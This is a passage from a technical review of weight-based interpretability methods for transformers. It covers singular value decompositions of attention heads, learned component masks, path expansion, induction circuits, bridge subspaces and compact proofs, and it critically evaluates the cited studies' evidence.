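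$$\begin{pmatrix}\sigma+\delta/2 & \varepsilon\\ \varepsilon & \sigma-\delta/2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its singular vectors rotate by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan 2\theta = 2\varepsilon/\delta$. What matters is the size of the perturbation relative to the gap, not relative to the gains themselves.

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) reports two singular components with nearly equal gains in head 7 of layer 9 of GPT-2 small. Component 0 has a gain of 9.23 and promotes "their" and "they", while component 1 has a gain of 8.87 and promotes "his" and "he". With a gap of only 0.36, a perturbation of 0.18, about 2% of either gain, would rotate the two by 22.5° and give each a substantial share of the other's direction. Exact ties are uncommon, because the 64 singular values of a typical OV matrix fall off roughly exponentially. But when two neighbouring values are this close, the plane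 the two vectors span is a safer unit of analysis than either vector alone.

An SVD also returns no more directions than the rank of the matrix, and they are always perpendicular. Models may represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Take three unit vectors $f_1, f_2, f_3$ in a plane at 120° to one another, and a matrix that reads and writes along all three:

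$$f_1f_1^\top + f_2f_2^\top + f_3f_3^\top = \tfrac32\, I.$$

The matrix's two singular values are both 1.5, so any perpendicular pair of directions in the plane is a valid choice of singular vectors. No such pair can include more than one of the three directions.

### Selecting components by their effect on the output

Ahmad and colleagues decompose every QK and OV matrix in GPT-2 small, and both matrices of every MLP layer, then learn from data which components a task needs instead of ranking them by gain. GPT-2's layers also add constant vectors, called biases, which an ordinary SVD of the weights would leave out. Ahmad and colleagues include them by appending a constant 1 to each input, which makes the bias one more row of the matrix.

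Each component gets a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that scales it. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks, to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\mathcal M}(y\mid x)\,\big] + \lambda\sum_k m_k.$$

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions differ from the original ones, and the second penalises every component that stays switched on. In the OV and MLP matrices, a component with a mask of zero still operates, but on activations from a corrupted prompt that calls for a different answer. A low mask therefore means that the component, though it may still be active, carries nothing that distinguishes the two prompts.

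The experiments covered three tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI). In the gender task, the model completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with the right pronoun. In the greater-than task, it completes "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" so that the second year is later than the first.

| Task | Components removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full model | Exact match |
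|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | 0.33 |

The gender result is good and the IOI result is fair. Ahmad and colleagues say that pruning also had minimal impact on the greater-than task. Exact match is a strict test for this task because many years are correct answers, but a score of 0.33 without an accuracy figure is weak support for their claim.

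The masks often disagree with the singular values. The clearest case is component 0 of head 7 in layer 11, which has a learned mask of only 0.000013. From the head's spectrum alone, it could be mistaken for the gender mechanism, because it promotes "herself", "her" and "she" and its gain of 22.07 is the largest among the listed pronoun components. But its average activation along the input direction is nearly the same when the answer is "he" (0.755) as when it is "she" (0.774), so its output differs by only 0.42 after multiplying by the gain. Component 0 of head 9 in layer 10 has a gain of only 9.15, but its activation changes from −0.273 to 0.652 between the two answers, so its output differs by 8.5.

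This is evidence against ranking by singular value, but it doesn't show that a matrix product would have done better. The ranking lacked information about which inputs the head receives, and multiplying the OV matrix by a later component's matrix would not have supplied it. Layer 11 is also the last layer of GPT-2 small, so no later layer reads the head's output.

Ahmad and colleagues then tested whether the pronoun components cause the prediction. They replaced each component's activation with its average for the opposite gender and added the resulting change to the final residual stream. At natural strength, this flipped 83.5% of "he" predictions to "she" but only 4.7% of "she" predictions to "he". The rates rose to 100% and 67% at double strength, and both were 100% at five times natural strength. The near-perfect control they describe therefore depends on amplification. Because they made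 the change after the last layer, it bypassed every later head that might read these components, so the experiment shows a direct effect on the output but not which links between layers the model uses.

Ahmad and colleagues' closer study of individual heads has a similar limit. They examine head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6), a name mover in the IOI circuit. The top component of its QK matrix responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of any sequence than to later tokens. The seventh component separates names from actions, with average scores of 3.52 for names and −4.44 for words like "went" and "gave". The twenty-eighth responds to names, usually more to a first mention than to a repeat. It has the highest learned mask value of the three, 0.97 against 0.64 for the seventh and 0.53 for the top one.

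In head 9.9, another name mover, one component scores the second mention of a name 2.31 points lower than the first. Ahmad and colleagues compare this to the work of the inhibition heads, which write to the queries of the name movers. Their signal could plausibly arrive through such a component, but the SVD of head 9.9 only shows what the head responds to and would be the same if the signal came from some other head. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that analysing each matrix independently may obscure interactions between components.

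A component can also look relevant without mattering. In head 9.1, one QK component scored the year in the greater-than prompt highest in 90.9% of cases, but its mask fell to almost zero. It may have been redundant, because several other components in the head also gave the year high scores and kept masks of 1.

*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) applies the single-matrix approach to MLP layers. It splits their weight matrices into rank-one "detector–effector units", in which one singular vector detects an input pattern and controls how strongly a paired vector contributes to the output. It then measures each unit's direct contribution to the model's predictions. In the GPT-2 family, this located the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary model, such as sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions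 from activations. As in the pronoun experiment, the measurement covers only one writer's direct effect on the output. A unit could have a small direct contribution but a large total effect if a later head reads it.

### Why singular vectors might match what the model uses

These studies assume that the model uses the directions an SVD returns. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) ask when that should be true of QK matrices. They define a feature as a direction in the residual stream that consistently represents a concept and has a function in the model.

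Suppose that stream vectors at the attending position are sums of features $x_1, x_2, \dots$ and those at the attended position are sums of features $y_1, y_2, \dots$, which form the columns of matrices $X$ and $Y$. A head should attend when $x_1$ meets $y_1$ and should ignore all other pairs. Ideally $x_1^\top W_{QK}\,y_1$ would be 1 and every other such product would be 0. With more features than dimensions this is generally impossible, and the best approximation in the least-squares sense is

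$$W_{QK} = \big(\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1\big)\big(\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1\big)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_X = XX^\top, \quad \Sigma_Y = YY^\top.$$

This matrix has rank one, so its singular vectors are $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ and $\Sigma_Y^{-1}y_1$, scaled to length one. If the features spread evenly in all directions, $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors coincide with $x_1$ and $y_1$. Franco and colleagues prove that a head trained through the softmax arrives at this matrix, but in their formal setting the attention pattern that the head learns to imitate comes from the same matrix. Proving that training recovers the matrix is a weaker result than proving that an all-or-nothing rule would lead to it.

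When features are uneven, the singular vector points in a different direction from the feature. Take a plane with two features, $x_1 = (1,0)$ and $x_2$ at 60° to it. The reader's singular vector lies along $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$, which is perpendicular to $x_2$ and 30° from $x_1$, because the reader must detect $x_1$ without responding to $x_2$. But a writer that signals $x_1$ adds a vector along $x_1$, so the cosine between its output direction and the reader's singular vector is only 0.87, even though the writer and reader are as well matched as they can be. Multiplying the singular vector by $\Sigma_X$ restores the feature's direction, and Franco and colleagues find that this correction improves the match considerably.

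To watch alignment develop, they trained a small model that learns its features and one attention head together. In one run with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to attend to 20 particular pairs of features, with target scores that declined from 26 to 7. All 40 features in those pairs ended up aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. The features moved during training and became nearly perpendicular, as singular vectors must be. The unequal targets matter because equal ones would have produced tied singular values, and the SVD could then have recovered only the subspace that the tied features share.

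A feature in a real language model serves many heads and MLP layers, so training is much less able to adjust it to suit any one of them. Franco and colleagues partly addressed this by freezing the features and making them as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2. The average cosine between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75. When the head handled more features than it has dimensions, some features shared singular vectors, but most singular vectors still matched a feature.

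### A test in language models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model in advance, so Franco and colleagues test a consequence of alignment. A head's score, leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, is a sum over the components of its QK matrix:

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j).$$

If singular vectors match features, and a head attends to a position because of one or two features, then only one or two terms should be large when the attention score is written as a sum over singular vectors. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the quantity decomposed is the attended position's score minus the average score of the other positions.

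They ran an IOI prompt through training checkpoints of Pythia-160M and examined the heads that earlier work had identified as the model's IOI circuit. Early in training, many components contributed to the difference. By the end, a few dominated in many of these heads, though not all. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values removed this effect, so a few large singular values cannot explain it. The largest contributions often came from components with some of the smallest singular values.

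One of their figures needs care. They report that one to four components typically suffice to reconstruct the score difference in Pythia, and that the number is also small for most heads in GPT-2 across 128 prompts. They count the fewest terms whose sum reaches or exceeds the total, and negative terms can make this number misleadingly small. If the terms are 3, 2, −2 and −1, the total is 2 and the first term alone exceeds it, although all four are sizeable. Their other measure compares absolute values with squares:

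$$S = \frac{\big(\tfrac1n\sum_k|a_k|\big)^2}{\tfrac1n\sum_k a_k^2}.$$

$S$ is 1 when all $n$ terms are equally large and $1/n$ when only one is nonzero. For the four terms above, $S$ is 0.89, which correctly indicates that they are not sparse. The rotation test is the better evidence because it used this measure.

Even so, sparsity does not prove alignment, although alignment implies it. Franco and colleagues do not directly examine features in real models, which they treat as out of scope. They also acknowledge that some singular vectors may simply follow directions that are overrepresented among a model's features.

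### Tracing a head's inputs with its own singular vectors

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition*, had already used this sparsity to look for the earlier heads in GPT-2 small that supply the signals determining where a given head attends on the IOI task. Much of an earlier head's output is irrelevant to the later head, so they searched for a low-dimensional part of each contribution, using the singular vectors of the later head's QK matrix as coordinates.

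Because the residual stream is a sum of contributions $\Delta_c(j)$, with the embeddings counted among them, each term of the reader's score splits further:

$$\sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)(v_k^\top x_j) = \sum_c \sigma_k\,(u_k^\top x_i)\,\big(v_k^\top \Delta_c(j)\big).$$

This split is exact if one takes layer normalisation's divisor from the same run. It shows how much each writer contributes through each of the reader's components on the key side, and the query side works the same way. The result is useful because it is sparse. A few components account for the score, and one can discard the rest because their contributions largely cancel.

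This procedure identifies links between layers without multiplying the weights of two heads together. In the earlier four-dimensional example, a writer that receives $b_1 + b_2$ adds $10\,e_1 + e_2$ to the stream. The reader's component 0 picks up only the $e_2$ part, about 1% of the vector's squared length, and amplifies it fivefold. The reader's SVD and one recorded activation are enough to find this channel, which is not apparent from the writer's spectrum.

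Such a channel can therefore be found without explicitly computing products of weight matrices, because running the model supplies the pairing between the two heads. If writer $c$ is an attention head that read $u_j$, its contribution is $W_{OV}^c u_j$, so $v_k^\top\Delta_c(j)$ equals $v_k^\top W_{OV}^c u_j$. Up to the reader's gain, this is one row of the K-composition product, which the forward pass has applied to one actual input.

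Working from activations also includes what a virtual weight leaves out, such as the writer's actual input and the divisor in layer normalisation. It shows where signals from several writers reinforce or cancel one another, but not whether those signals matter for the model's behaviour, since a head's attention can change without affecting the answer. Franco and colleagues cite a later paper by Franco and Crovella, *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), as evidence that features found this way causally affect the model's performance. They also cite its finding that some singular vectors are nearly identical across several heads, so one signal could steer all of them.

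The trace depends on the prompts. If the writer in the example receives only $b_1$, it writes only along $e_1$, and the trace shows no connection. The product of the two matrices still contains the channel and gives $b_2$ as the input that would activate it. A researcher who already has a task and a set of prompts may therefore need only the reader's singular vectors and a forward pass, but someone searching a model for mechanisms that nobody has thought to test has no prompts to run.

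## Small trained models whose paths can be multiplied out

A transformer with one or two attention layers and no MLP layers can be studied without first choosing a task or prompts. Every route from an input token to an output score is a product of a few matrices, so one can compute all the products and run the model to check the hypotheses drawn from them. Elhage and colleagues did this with small models trained on text. Most of the models had 12 heads of 64 dimensions per layer.

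### Expanding a model into paths

A model with no layers uses the embedding $W_E$ to turn each token into a stream vector and the unembedding $W_U$ to turn that vector into next-token scores, so the whole model is the product $W_U W_E$. Its scores depend only on the current token, and the best it can do is learn how often each token follows another.

An attention layer keeps the stream and adds its heads' outputs. Write $A \otimes W$ for the operation that mixes positions according to $A$ and multiplies the vector at each position by $W$. With $H_1$ and $H_2$ as the sets of heads in the two layers, the model is

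$$T = (\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_{r\in H_2}A^r\otimes W_{OV}^r\Big)\Big(\mathrm{Id}+\sum_{w\in H_1}A^w\otimes W_{OV}^w\Big)(\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_E).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route:

$$T = \mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E \;+\! \sum_{h\in H_1\cup H_2}\! A^h\otimes W_UW_{OV}^hW_E \;+\! \sum_{r\in H_2,\,w\in H_1}\! A^rA^w\otimes W_UW_{OV}^rW_{OV}^wW_E.$$

This is called path expansion. The first term is the direct path, the middle sum has one path for each head acting alone, and the last sum has one virtual attention head for each pair of heads, one from each layer. With 12 heads in each layer, that makes 1 direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 virtual heads. The expansion is exact except for the divisor in layer normalisation.

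Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. For a single head, an entry gives how much attending to one token raises the score of another. With about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so one can look up particular pairs but needs a summary to describe the whole table.

The expansion takes the attention patterns as given, although they also depend on the tokens. In a one-layer model, each head has a second table, $W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E$, which scores each token's attention to each other token. Two separate tables cannot represent every combination of three tokens. If a head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because attending to "keep" promotes "mind" and "bay" whether the current word is "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in their one-layer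 models.

One can expand a second-layer head's attention scores in the same way, which gives the Q- and K-composition terms derived earlier.

### How much each length of path contributes

A model does not store its virtual heads, so nobody can switch one off directly. Elhage and colleagues measured their joint effect by running the model several times:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
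2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zero to the stream in its place. Every head now reads only the embeddings, and the loss is that of the direct path alone.
3. Run it again with the saved patterns, adding the head outputs saved in step 2. The loss is now that of the direct path and the single-head paths together. The second-layer heads now read first-layer outputs, so their newly saved outputs include the two-head paths.
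4. Run it once more with the newly saved outputs. In a two-layer model, this restores every path.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of one more head in the path. In the two-layer model studied most closely, the virtual heads had only a small effect. Among the single-head paths, those through the second layer deserved the most attention.

The experiment shows only that this model makes little use of V-composition. Q- and K-composition may still matter, because the saved attention patterns already contain their effects. A second-layer head therefore counts as a single-head path even if a first-layer head determined where it attends. Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger models, where there are far more of them.

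### The induction circuit as a product

The composition scores of the same model showed one main connection. A first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token had high K-composition scores with several second-layer heads, which turned out to be induction heads.

The product for this connection explains how they work. Let $w$ be the previous-token head, $r$ the induction head, and $t_i$ the token at position $i$, written as a vector with a single 1. If $w$ attends only to the previous position, its contribution to the score for $i$ attending to $j$ through K-composition is, leaving out the factor $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$,

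$$t_i^\top\,\big(W_E^\top\,W_{QK}^r\,W_{OV}^w\,W_E\big)\,t_{j-1}.$$

The bracket is another token-by-token table, but it compares the current token with the one before position $j$. In "The cat sat … The cat", $i$ is the second "cat", $j$ is "sat", and $t_{j-1}$ is the first "cat". If the table's diagonal entries are the largest, a token matches itself best, so the head attends to "sat". The head's other table, $W_UW_{OV}^rW_E$, must also have large diagonal entries so that attending to "sat" raises the score of "sat".

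A simplified case shows why neither head's matrices reveal this on their own. Suppose the token embeddings lie in a subspace $\mathcal T$ of the stream, and the previous-token head copies them without changing their lengths into a separate subspace $\mathcal S$. Call its OV matrix $G$. Let the induction head's QK matrix be $G^\top$, which moves vectors from $\mathcal S$ back to $\mathcal T$ before comparing them with the query. The product is

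$$W_{QK}^rW_{OV}^w = G^\top G,$$

which is the identity on $\mathcal T$, so every token matches itself. All the nonzero singular values of both matrices equal 1, which leaves their individual singular vectors undefined. The induction head's own token table, $W_E^\top G^\top W_E$, is zero everywhere because the embeddings have no part in $\mathcal S$.

If we replace the previous-token head's matrix with $HG$, where $H$ rotates $\mathcal S$, the matrix keeps the same singular values and still reads from and writes to the same subspaces. The induction head is also unchanged. But the product becomes $G^\top HG$, a rotation of $\mathcal T$ that can match "cat" with an unrelated token, and the circuit no longer works. The circuit depends on both heads using the same direction in $\mathcal S$ for each token.

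The composition score does not detect the difference either, because a rotation has the same Frobenius norm as the identity. If $H$ reverses every direction, the product is minus the identity on $\mathcal T$ and the score is unchanged, but the head now avoids positions that follow an earlier copy of the current token.

Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to test what the product does, not only how large it is. If an eigenvector of a token-by-token table has a positive eigenvalue, it is a combination of tokens that raises its own score. A table that copies or matches tokens should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues, while a random table has about as many negative as positive ones. This test classified 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads, which matched the results of reading the tables by hand. In the two-layer model, all the induction heads had strongly positive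 eigenvalues in both the K-composition table and the OV table.

The K-composition result adds information beyond the high K-composition scores that first drew attention to these heads, because a high score does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues, as the reversed example shows. The OV result is even more independent of those scores, because K-composition does not involve the induction head's OV matrix.

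The test can mislead in individual cases. This table has eigenvalues 1 and 3:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1 & -2\\ 4 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

But its first token lowers its own score by 1. The eigenvalues have the same sum as the diagonal entries (the trace), so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own scores on average.

The composition diagram in the original article contained the Frobenius norm error described earlier. The faulty formula happened to measure whether the induction head builds its queries from the same directions that the previous-token head copies. An induction circuit needs this agreement, so the diagram highlighted it and hid other composition. In the corrected diagram, the link to the previous-token head is as important as before, but two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. This would let them match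 more than a single token.

### When the match appears in training

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, tracked such a product during the training of a still smaller model, with two attention layers of one head each and no MLP layers. The stream has 64 dimensions, the vocabulary has 64 tokens, and each training sequence is 64 tokens long. Each sequence contains two copies of a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens, with random filler around both, and the model is tested on predicting the second copy.

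A model could lower its loss without learning to copy, because some tokens in the training data are much more common than others. Song and colleagues therefore also tested their model on sequences in which all tokens are equally common and the repeated segment is 25 tokens long. Only a model that has learned the copying rule should do well on these sequences.

At first the two-layer model learned only which tokens are common, so its error fell on sequences like the training data but not on the new kind. Around step 2,000, both errors dropped abruptly. A one-layer model trained on the same data was still in the first phase after 20,000 steps, and its predicted probabilities nearly matched the overall token frequencies. This is the expected result if copying depends on a connection between two layers.

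To measure the connection, Song and colleagues computed the product $M = W_{QK}W_{OV}$ of the second layer's QK matrix and the first layer's OV matrix, and gave it a diagonal score:

$$z = \frac{\text{mean of the diagonal entries} - \text{mean of all entries}}{\text{standard deviation of all entries}}.$$

It may seem odd to look at the diagonal when the individual coordinates of the stream have no meaning. But if the entries of $M$ average to about zero, the score is close to

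$$z \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(M)}{\lVert M\rVert_F},$$

and neither the trace nor the norm changes when one rotates the stream. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, which makes the diagonal score a close relative of the eigenvalue test. For the identity matrix in 64 dimensions $z$ is about 8, and for a random matrix it is typically within a few tenths of zero. Unlike the composition score, it would separate the working circuit in the example above from the reversed one.

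Their second score compares the two matrices' leading singular directions. Let the columns of $U$ be the 10 strongest input directions of $W_{QK}$ and those of $V$ the 10 strongest output directions of $W_{OV}$. The subspace matching score is

$$\sigma_{\max}(U^\top V),$$

the cosine of the smallest principal angle between the two subspaces. In terms of the matrix $\Theta$, which compares all of the reader's directions with all of the writer's, it is the largest singular value of the top-left 10 by 10 block.

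This score has a high chance level in such a small model. Two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 64-dimensional space usually contain a pair of directions with a cosine of about 0.7, so a score has to be well above 0.7 to mean much. The score also reaches 1 even if the subspaces share only one direction. Song and colleagues also tried averaging over all 10 principal angles, which lowers the chance level to about 0.4, and using subspaces of 5, 15 and 20 dimensions. The results were qualitatively the same.

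Both scores jumped when the errors fell. By the end of training, the first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, even in sequences of completely random tokens. Song and colleagues also multiplied $M$ on both sides by the token embeddings, which gives the induction circuit's token-by-token table, and counted how often a token's best match was itself. This count measures token matching separately from position, and it supported their account that the first layer shifts information by one position and the second layer matches tokens.

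A further experiment gives some evidence that the match comes from learning the copying rule and not from training in general. The repeated segments were drawn from a fixed pool. With a pool of 1,000 segments, the model still learned to copy, and the scores developed as before. With fewer than 740, it failed to generalise within 20,000 steps, and with a small pool it could memorise the segments instead. In a model trained on only 100 segments, the scores followed very different curves, and neither head's attention reflected the repetition in new test sequences.

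These experiments show a close association but not a cause, since Song and colleagues did not alter the product during training to test whether copying would still appear. Because the match between layers and the copying behaviour jump together, it is also unclear whether the match forms first or at the same time.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, observed composition before the behaviour appeared. They trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on ordinary text. They divided training into stages at the points where their estimate of the local learning coefficient levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage. This coefficient is lower when there are more ways to change the weights slightly without changing the loss.

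| Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow which. |
| 900–6,500 | It learns common longer sequences and starts to use position. The heads of the future induction circuit begin to compose. |
| 6,500–8,500 | The circuit's first-layer heads increasingly attend to the previous token. |
| 8,500–17,000 | The second-layer heads become induction heads, and the model gets better at using earlier text. |

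The composition came well before the induction behaviour. Hoogland and colleagues go slightly too far in concluding that the foundations of the circuit are in place before any measurable change in outputs or attention patterns, because they also report that, in the same stage, some first-layer heads began attending more to the previous token.

They also knew the outcome when they chose which heads to follow, and they used the composition scores to pick out the heads in the circuit. A rising score could predict a circuit in advance only if the scores of most other pairs of heads stayed flat over the same steps. The stage boundaries were similar in five training runs, but the detailed account comes from one of them.

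The two studies need not conflict. The copying model had almost nothing else to learn, whereas the text model spent thousands of steps on simpler regularities first. The studies also used different measures. Composition scores rise as soon as one head reads from the directions another head writes to, but the diagonal score rises only when the product starts to match vectors with themselves. A shared subspace could therefore form before the precise matching does.

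### A shared subspace in pretrained models

Song and colleagues also looked for this match in ordinary language models. To find the relevant heads, they ran each model on 100 sequences of 25 random tokens followed by the same 25 tokens. They ranked all heads by how much they attended to the previous token, and separately by how much they attended to the token that an induction head should copy. Because this selection uses attention patterns, not weights, the products of the heads' weight matrices can serve as a separate test.

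Their largest experiments removed the top-ranked induction heads by setting their attention to zero. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads and averaged over five random choices. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, with 100 questions in each test:

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Without induction heads | Without random heads |
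|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 50 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama2-70B | 100 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.52 |
| Llama2-70B | 250 | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama3-70B | 100 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Llama3-70B | 250 | 0.89 | 0.51 | 0.87 |

In Llama2-70B, induction heads matter much more than random heads. Llama3-70B loses no accuracy when 100 induction heads are removed, but its accuracy falls sharply when 250 are. On other tasks, including indirect object identification, models still performed well without 50 induction heads when the prompts used ordinary names, but not when the names were replaced with arbitrary symbols. These experiments measure how important the heads are, but they don't test whether the heads depend on a match with earlier heads' weights.

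Song and colleagues compared weights in ten models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma2-9B. Products of top previous-token heads and top induction heads had much larger diagonal scores than products of random OV and QK matrices, and the leading singular subspaces of the two kinds of head also overlapped more. The match found in the copying model is therefore also present in models that were not trained specifically to copy.

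However, some of the matched weights cannot be connections, so a good match does not by itself establish a channel, even when both heads behave as expected. Song and colleagues kept the heads that appeared in pairs with a diagonal score of at least 2.3, up to ten of each kind. Their list for GPT-2 small includes head 3 of layer 9 as a previous-token head, but the last induction head on the list is also in layer 9. Heads can only write to heads in later layers, so this previous-token head cannot feed any of the listed induction heads. Their lists for Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Pythia-7B also contain previous-token heads that come after every listed induction head.

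Such matches would make sense if many heads of each kind use the same directions, whether or not a particular pair communicates. Song and colleagues propose just this, and call the common directions a bridge subspace. In the ideal case they describe, with $P$ and $B$ each having $k$ perpendicular unit columns, every previous-token head and every induction head has, up to noise, the matrices

$$W_{OV} = BP^\top, \qquad W_{QK} = PB^\top, \qquad W_{QK}W_{OV} = PP^\top.$$

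The columns of $B$ span the bridge. Because $B^\top B$ is the identity, $B$ cancels from the product, and the remaining product matches a vector with itself within the span of $P$.

If heads of the same kind use the same bridge, they should be interchangeable. To test this, Song and colleagues shuffled the QK matrices among the selected induction heads, and the OV matrices among the selected previous-token heads. The models' ability to continue a repeated random sequence fell only mildly. It fell much more when they substituted matrices from random other heads, but this control is fairly weak, because a random head probably does something unrelated to copying. The mild effect of shuffling is more informative, though less so in models with few selected heads. Falcon-7B had only one selected previous-token head, so there was no other OV matrix to swap with.

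The last experiment tests the subspace itself. Song and colleagues stacked the QK matrices of the selected induction heads and took the leading input directions of the stack, using the SVD. This gave 50 directions in GPT-2 small and about 5% of the stream's dimensions in the other models, such as 200 of 4,096 in Llama2-7B. With these directions as the columns of $V$, they edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores in one of two ways:

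$$\text{keep: } W_{QK}\to W_{QK}VV^\top, \qquad \text{remove: } W_{QK}\to W_{QK}(I-VV^\top).$$

Keeping only the bridge directions reduced copying accuracy slightly, while removing them reduced it heavily. The second result is weaker evidence, because removing the strongest directions of a QK matrix would probably damage most heads. The first result shows that whatever these heads need from the keys to copy lies within a small part of the stream.

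Both edits take their directions from the induction heads alone and use no OV matrix. Song and colleagues use the pairing of heads only to select which matrices to stack. The evidence that previous-token heads write into this part of the stream comes from the diagonal and subspace matching scores, not from the edits.

In this circuit, unlike in the four-dimensional example, the connection runs through strong components of both matrices, so an SVD of either head alone would list the relevant directions near the top. But the spectrum would not show which of the leading directions a previous-token head writes to, or that many other heads share them. The subspace matching score cannot detect a connection that runs through weak components, because it is computed from only the leading directions.

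### The SVD of a complete path

The experiments so far summarise products using norms, traces and subspaces. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) decomposed a complete path from tokens to attention scores and read a mechanism directly from its singular vectors. Their model has one layer with one head, so the path combines the head with the embeddings and not with another layer. But the experiment directly tests what an SVD finds in a composed matrix when the whole computation is simple enough to check.

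The model receives four numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. Its stream has 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. For each copy they computed the SVD of the table

$$W_E^\top\,W_{QK}\,W_E,$$

after adding the position embedding of the last position to the query side and the average position embedding to the key side. The entry for two numbers gives the score for one attending to the other.

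The table is nearly rank one. Its largest singular value averages about 7,800 and the second only about 13, a ratio of roughly 620. The leading query-side singular vector has almost the same value, 0.124, in all 64 entries, so the current number hardly affects where the head attends. The leading key-side vector increases steadily with the number, so the head attends more to larger numbers. After division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the attention score rises by 1.236 on average for each step up in the number, which multiplies the attention weight by about 3.4.

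In the OV table $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, attending to a number above about 6 raises that number's score more than any other number's. Smaller numbers can cause errors only when all four inputs are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The model therefore attends to the largest number and copies it. The singular vectors of $W_{QK}$ alone are directions in the 32-dimensional residual stream, and finding out that the important one represents size requires the embeddings.

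Gross and colleagues then asked how much of the model's accuracy they could prove using this explanation. They wrote computer-assisted proofs that a model is right on at least a certain fraction of all 16.8 million possible inputs. The shorter proofs replace part of the computation with a simplified description, so they must allow for the largest error that the omitted details could cause.

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
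|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 0.999 |
| Multiply out the paths and check combinations of three tokens | 0.953 |
| Check combinations of two tokens, using the full attention table | 0.702 |
| The same, but with a low-rank attention table and a careful bound on the remainder | 0.675 |
| The same, but with a bound on the remainder from its SVD alone | 0.284 |

The remainder can explain the fall from 0.702 to 0.284 even though it is 620 times smaller than the leading component. Its largest singular value is 13, so it can change the difference between two scores for the same query by up to $13\sqrt2$, or about 18. Dividing by $\sqrt{32}$ gives 3.3, whereas the leading component separates neighbouring numbers by only 1.236. In the worst case, the remainder could make the head score a number higher than one that is larger by 1 or 2.

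The careful bound avoids most of this loss by directly estimating how much the entries in a row of the remainder can differ. The SVD bound tended to give better guarantees for trained models whose attention table was closer to rank one, and the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for about 41% of the variation. The guarantee is low because of what the proof cannot rule out, even though the models are right almost every time.

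Gross and colleagues also tried to avoid decomposing the product by approximating each factor separately with a rank-one matrix, but the resulting guarantee was trivial. Errors in separate factors can compound. If each of four factors had a remainder one tenth the size of its leading component, the product's remainder could be as large as $1.1^4 - 1$, or 46%, of its leading component. The actual remainder is about 0.2%, so the errors do not compound this way in the trained models. Gross and colleagues found no way to establish this except by multiplying the matrices.

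## A known circuit in GPT-2, traced by splitting heads into singular components

Song and colleagues compared previous-token and induction heads as groups, whereas Merullo and colleagues asked whether the weights alone reveal individual links between heads in GPT-2 small. They chose links that earlier work had established by running the model. Duplicate-token head 3.0 (layer 3, head 0) feeds inhibition head 7.9 through V-composition. The inhibition heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 feed name-mover head 9.9 through Q-composition. Previous-token head 4.11 feeds induction head 5.5 through K-composition.

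Composition scores between whole heads weren't reliably higher for heads known to interact than for random ones. Merullo and colleagues note that Singh and colleagues (2024) also found the score very noisy outside toy models.

### Scoring one component at a time

They therefore split one head of each pair into its 64 singular components and scored each component separately against the other head. If the writer's $\ell$-th component is $s_\ell a_\ell b_\ell^\top$, its score with a reader $R$ is

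$$C(R,W_\ell)=\frac{\lVert R\,s_\ell a_\ell b_\ell^\top\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,s_\ell}=\frac{\lVert R\,a_\ell\rVert}{\lVert R\rVert_F}.$$

The gain $s_\ell$ cancels, so the score depends only on how well the reader picks up the direction $a_\ell$, not on how strongly the head writes along it. The score of a whole head can fail to show such a match, as in the four-dimensional example.

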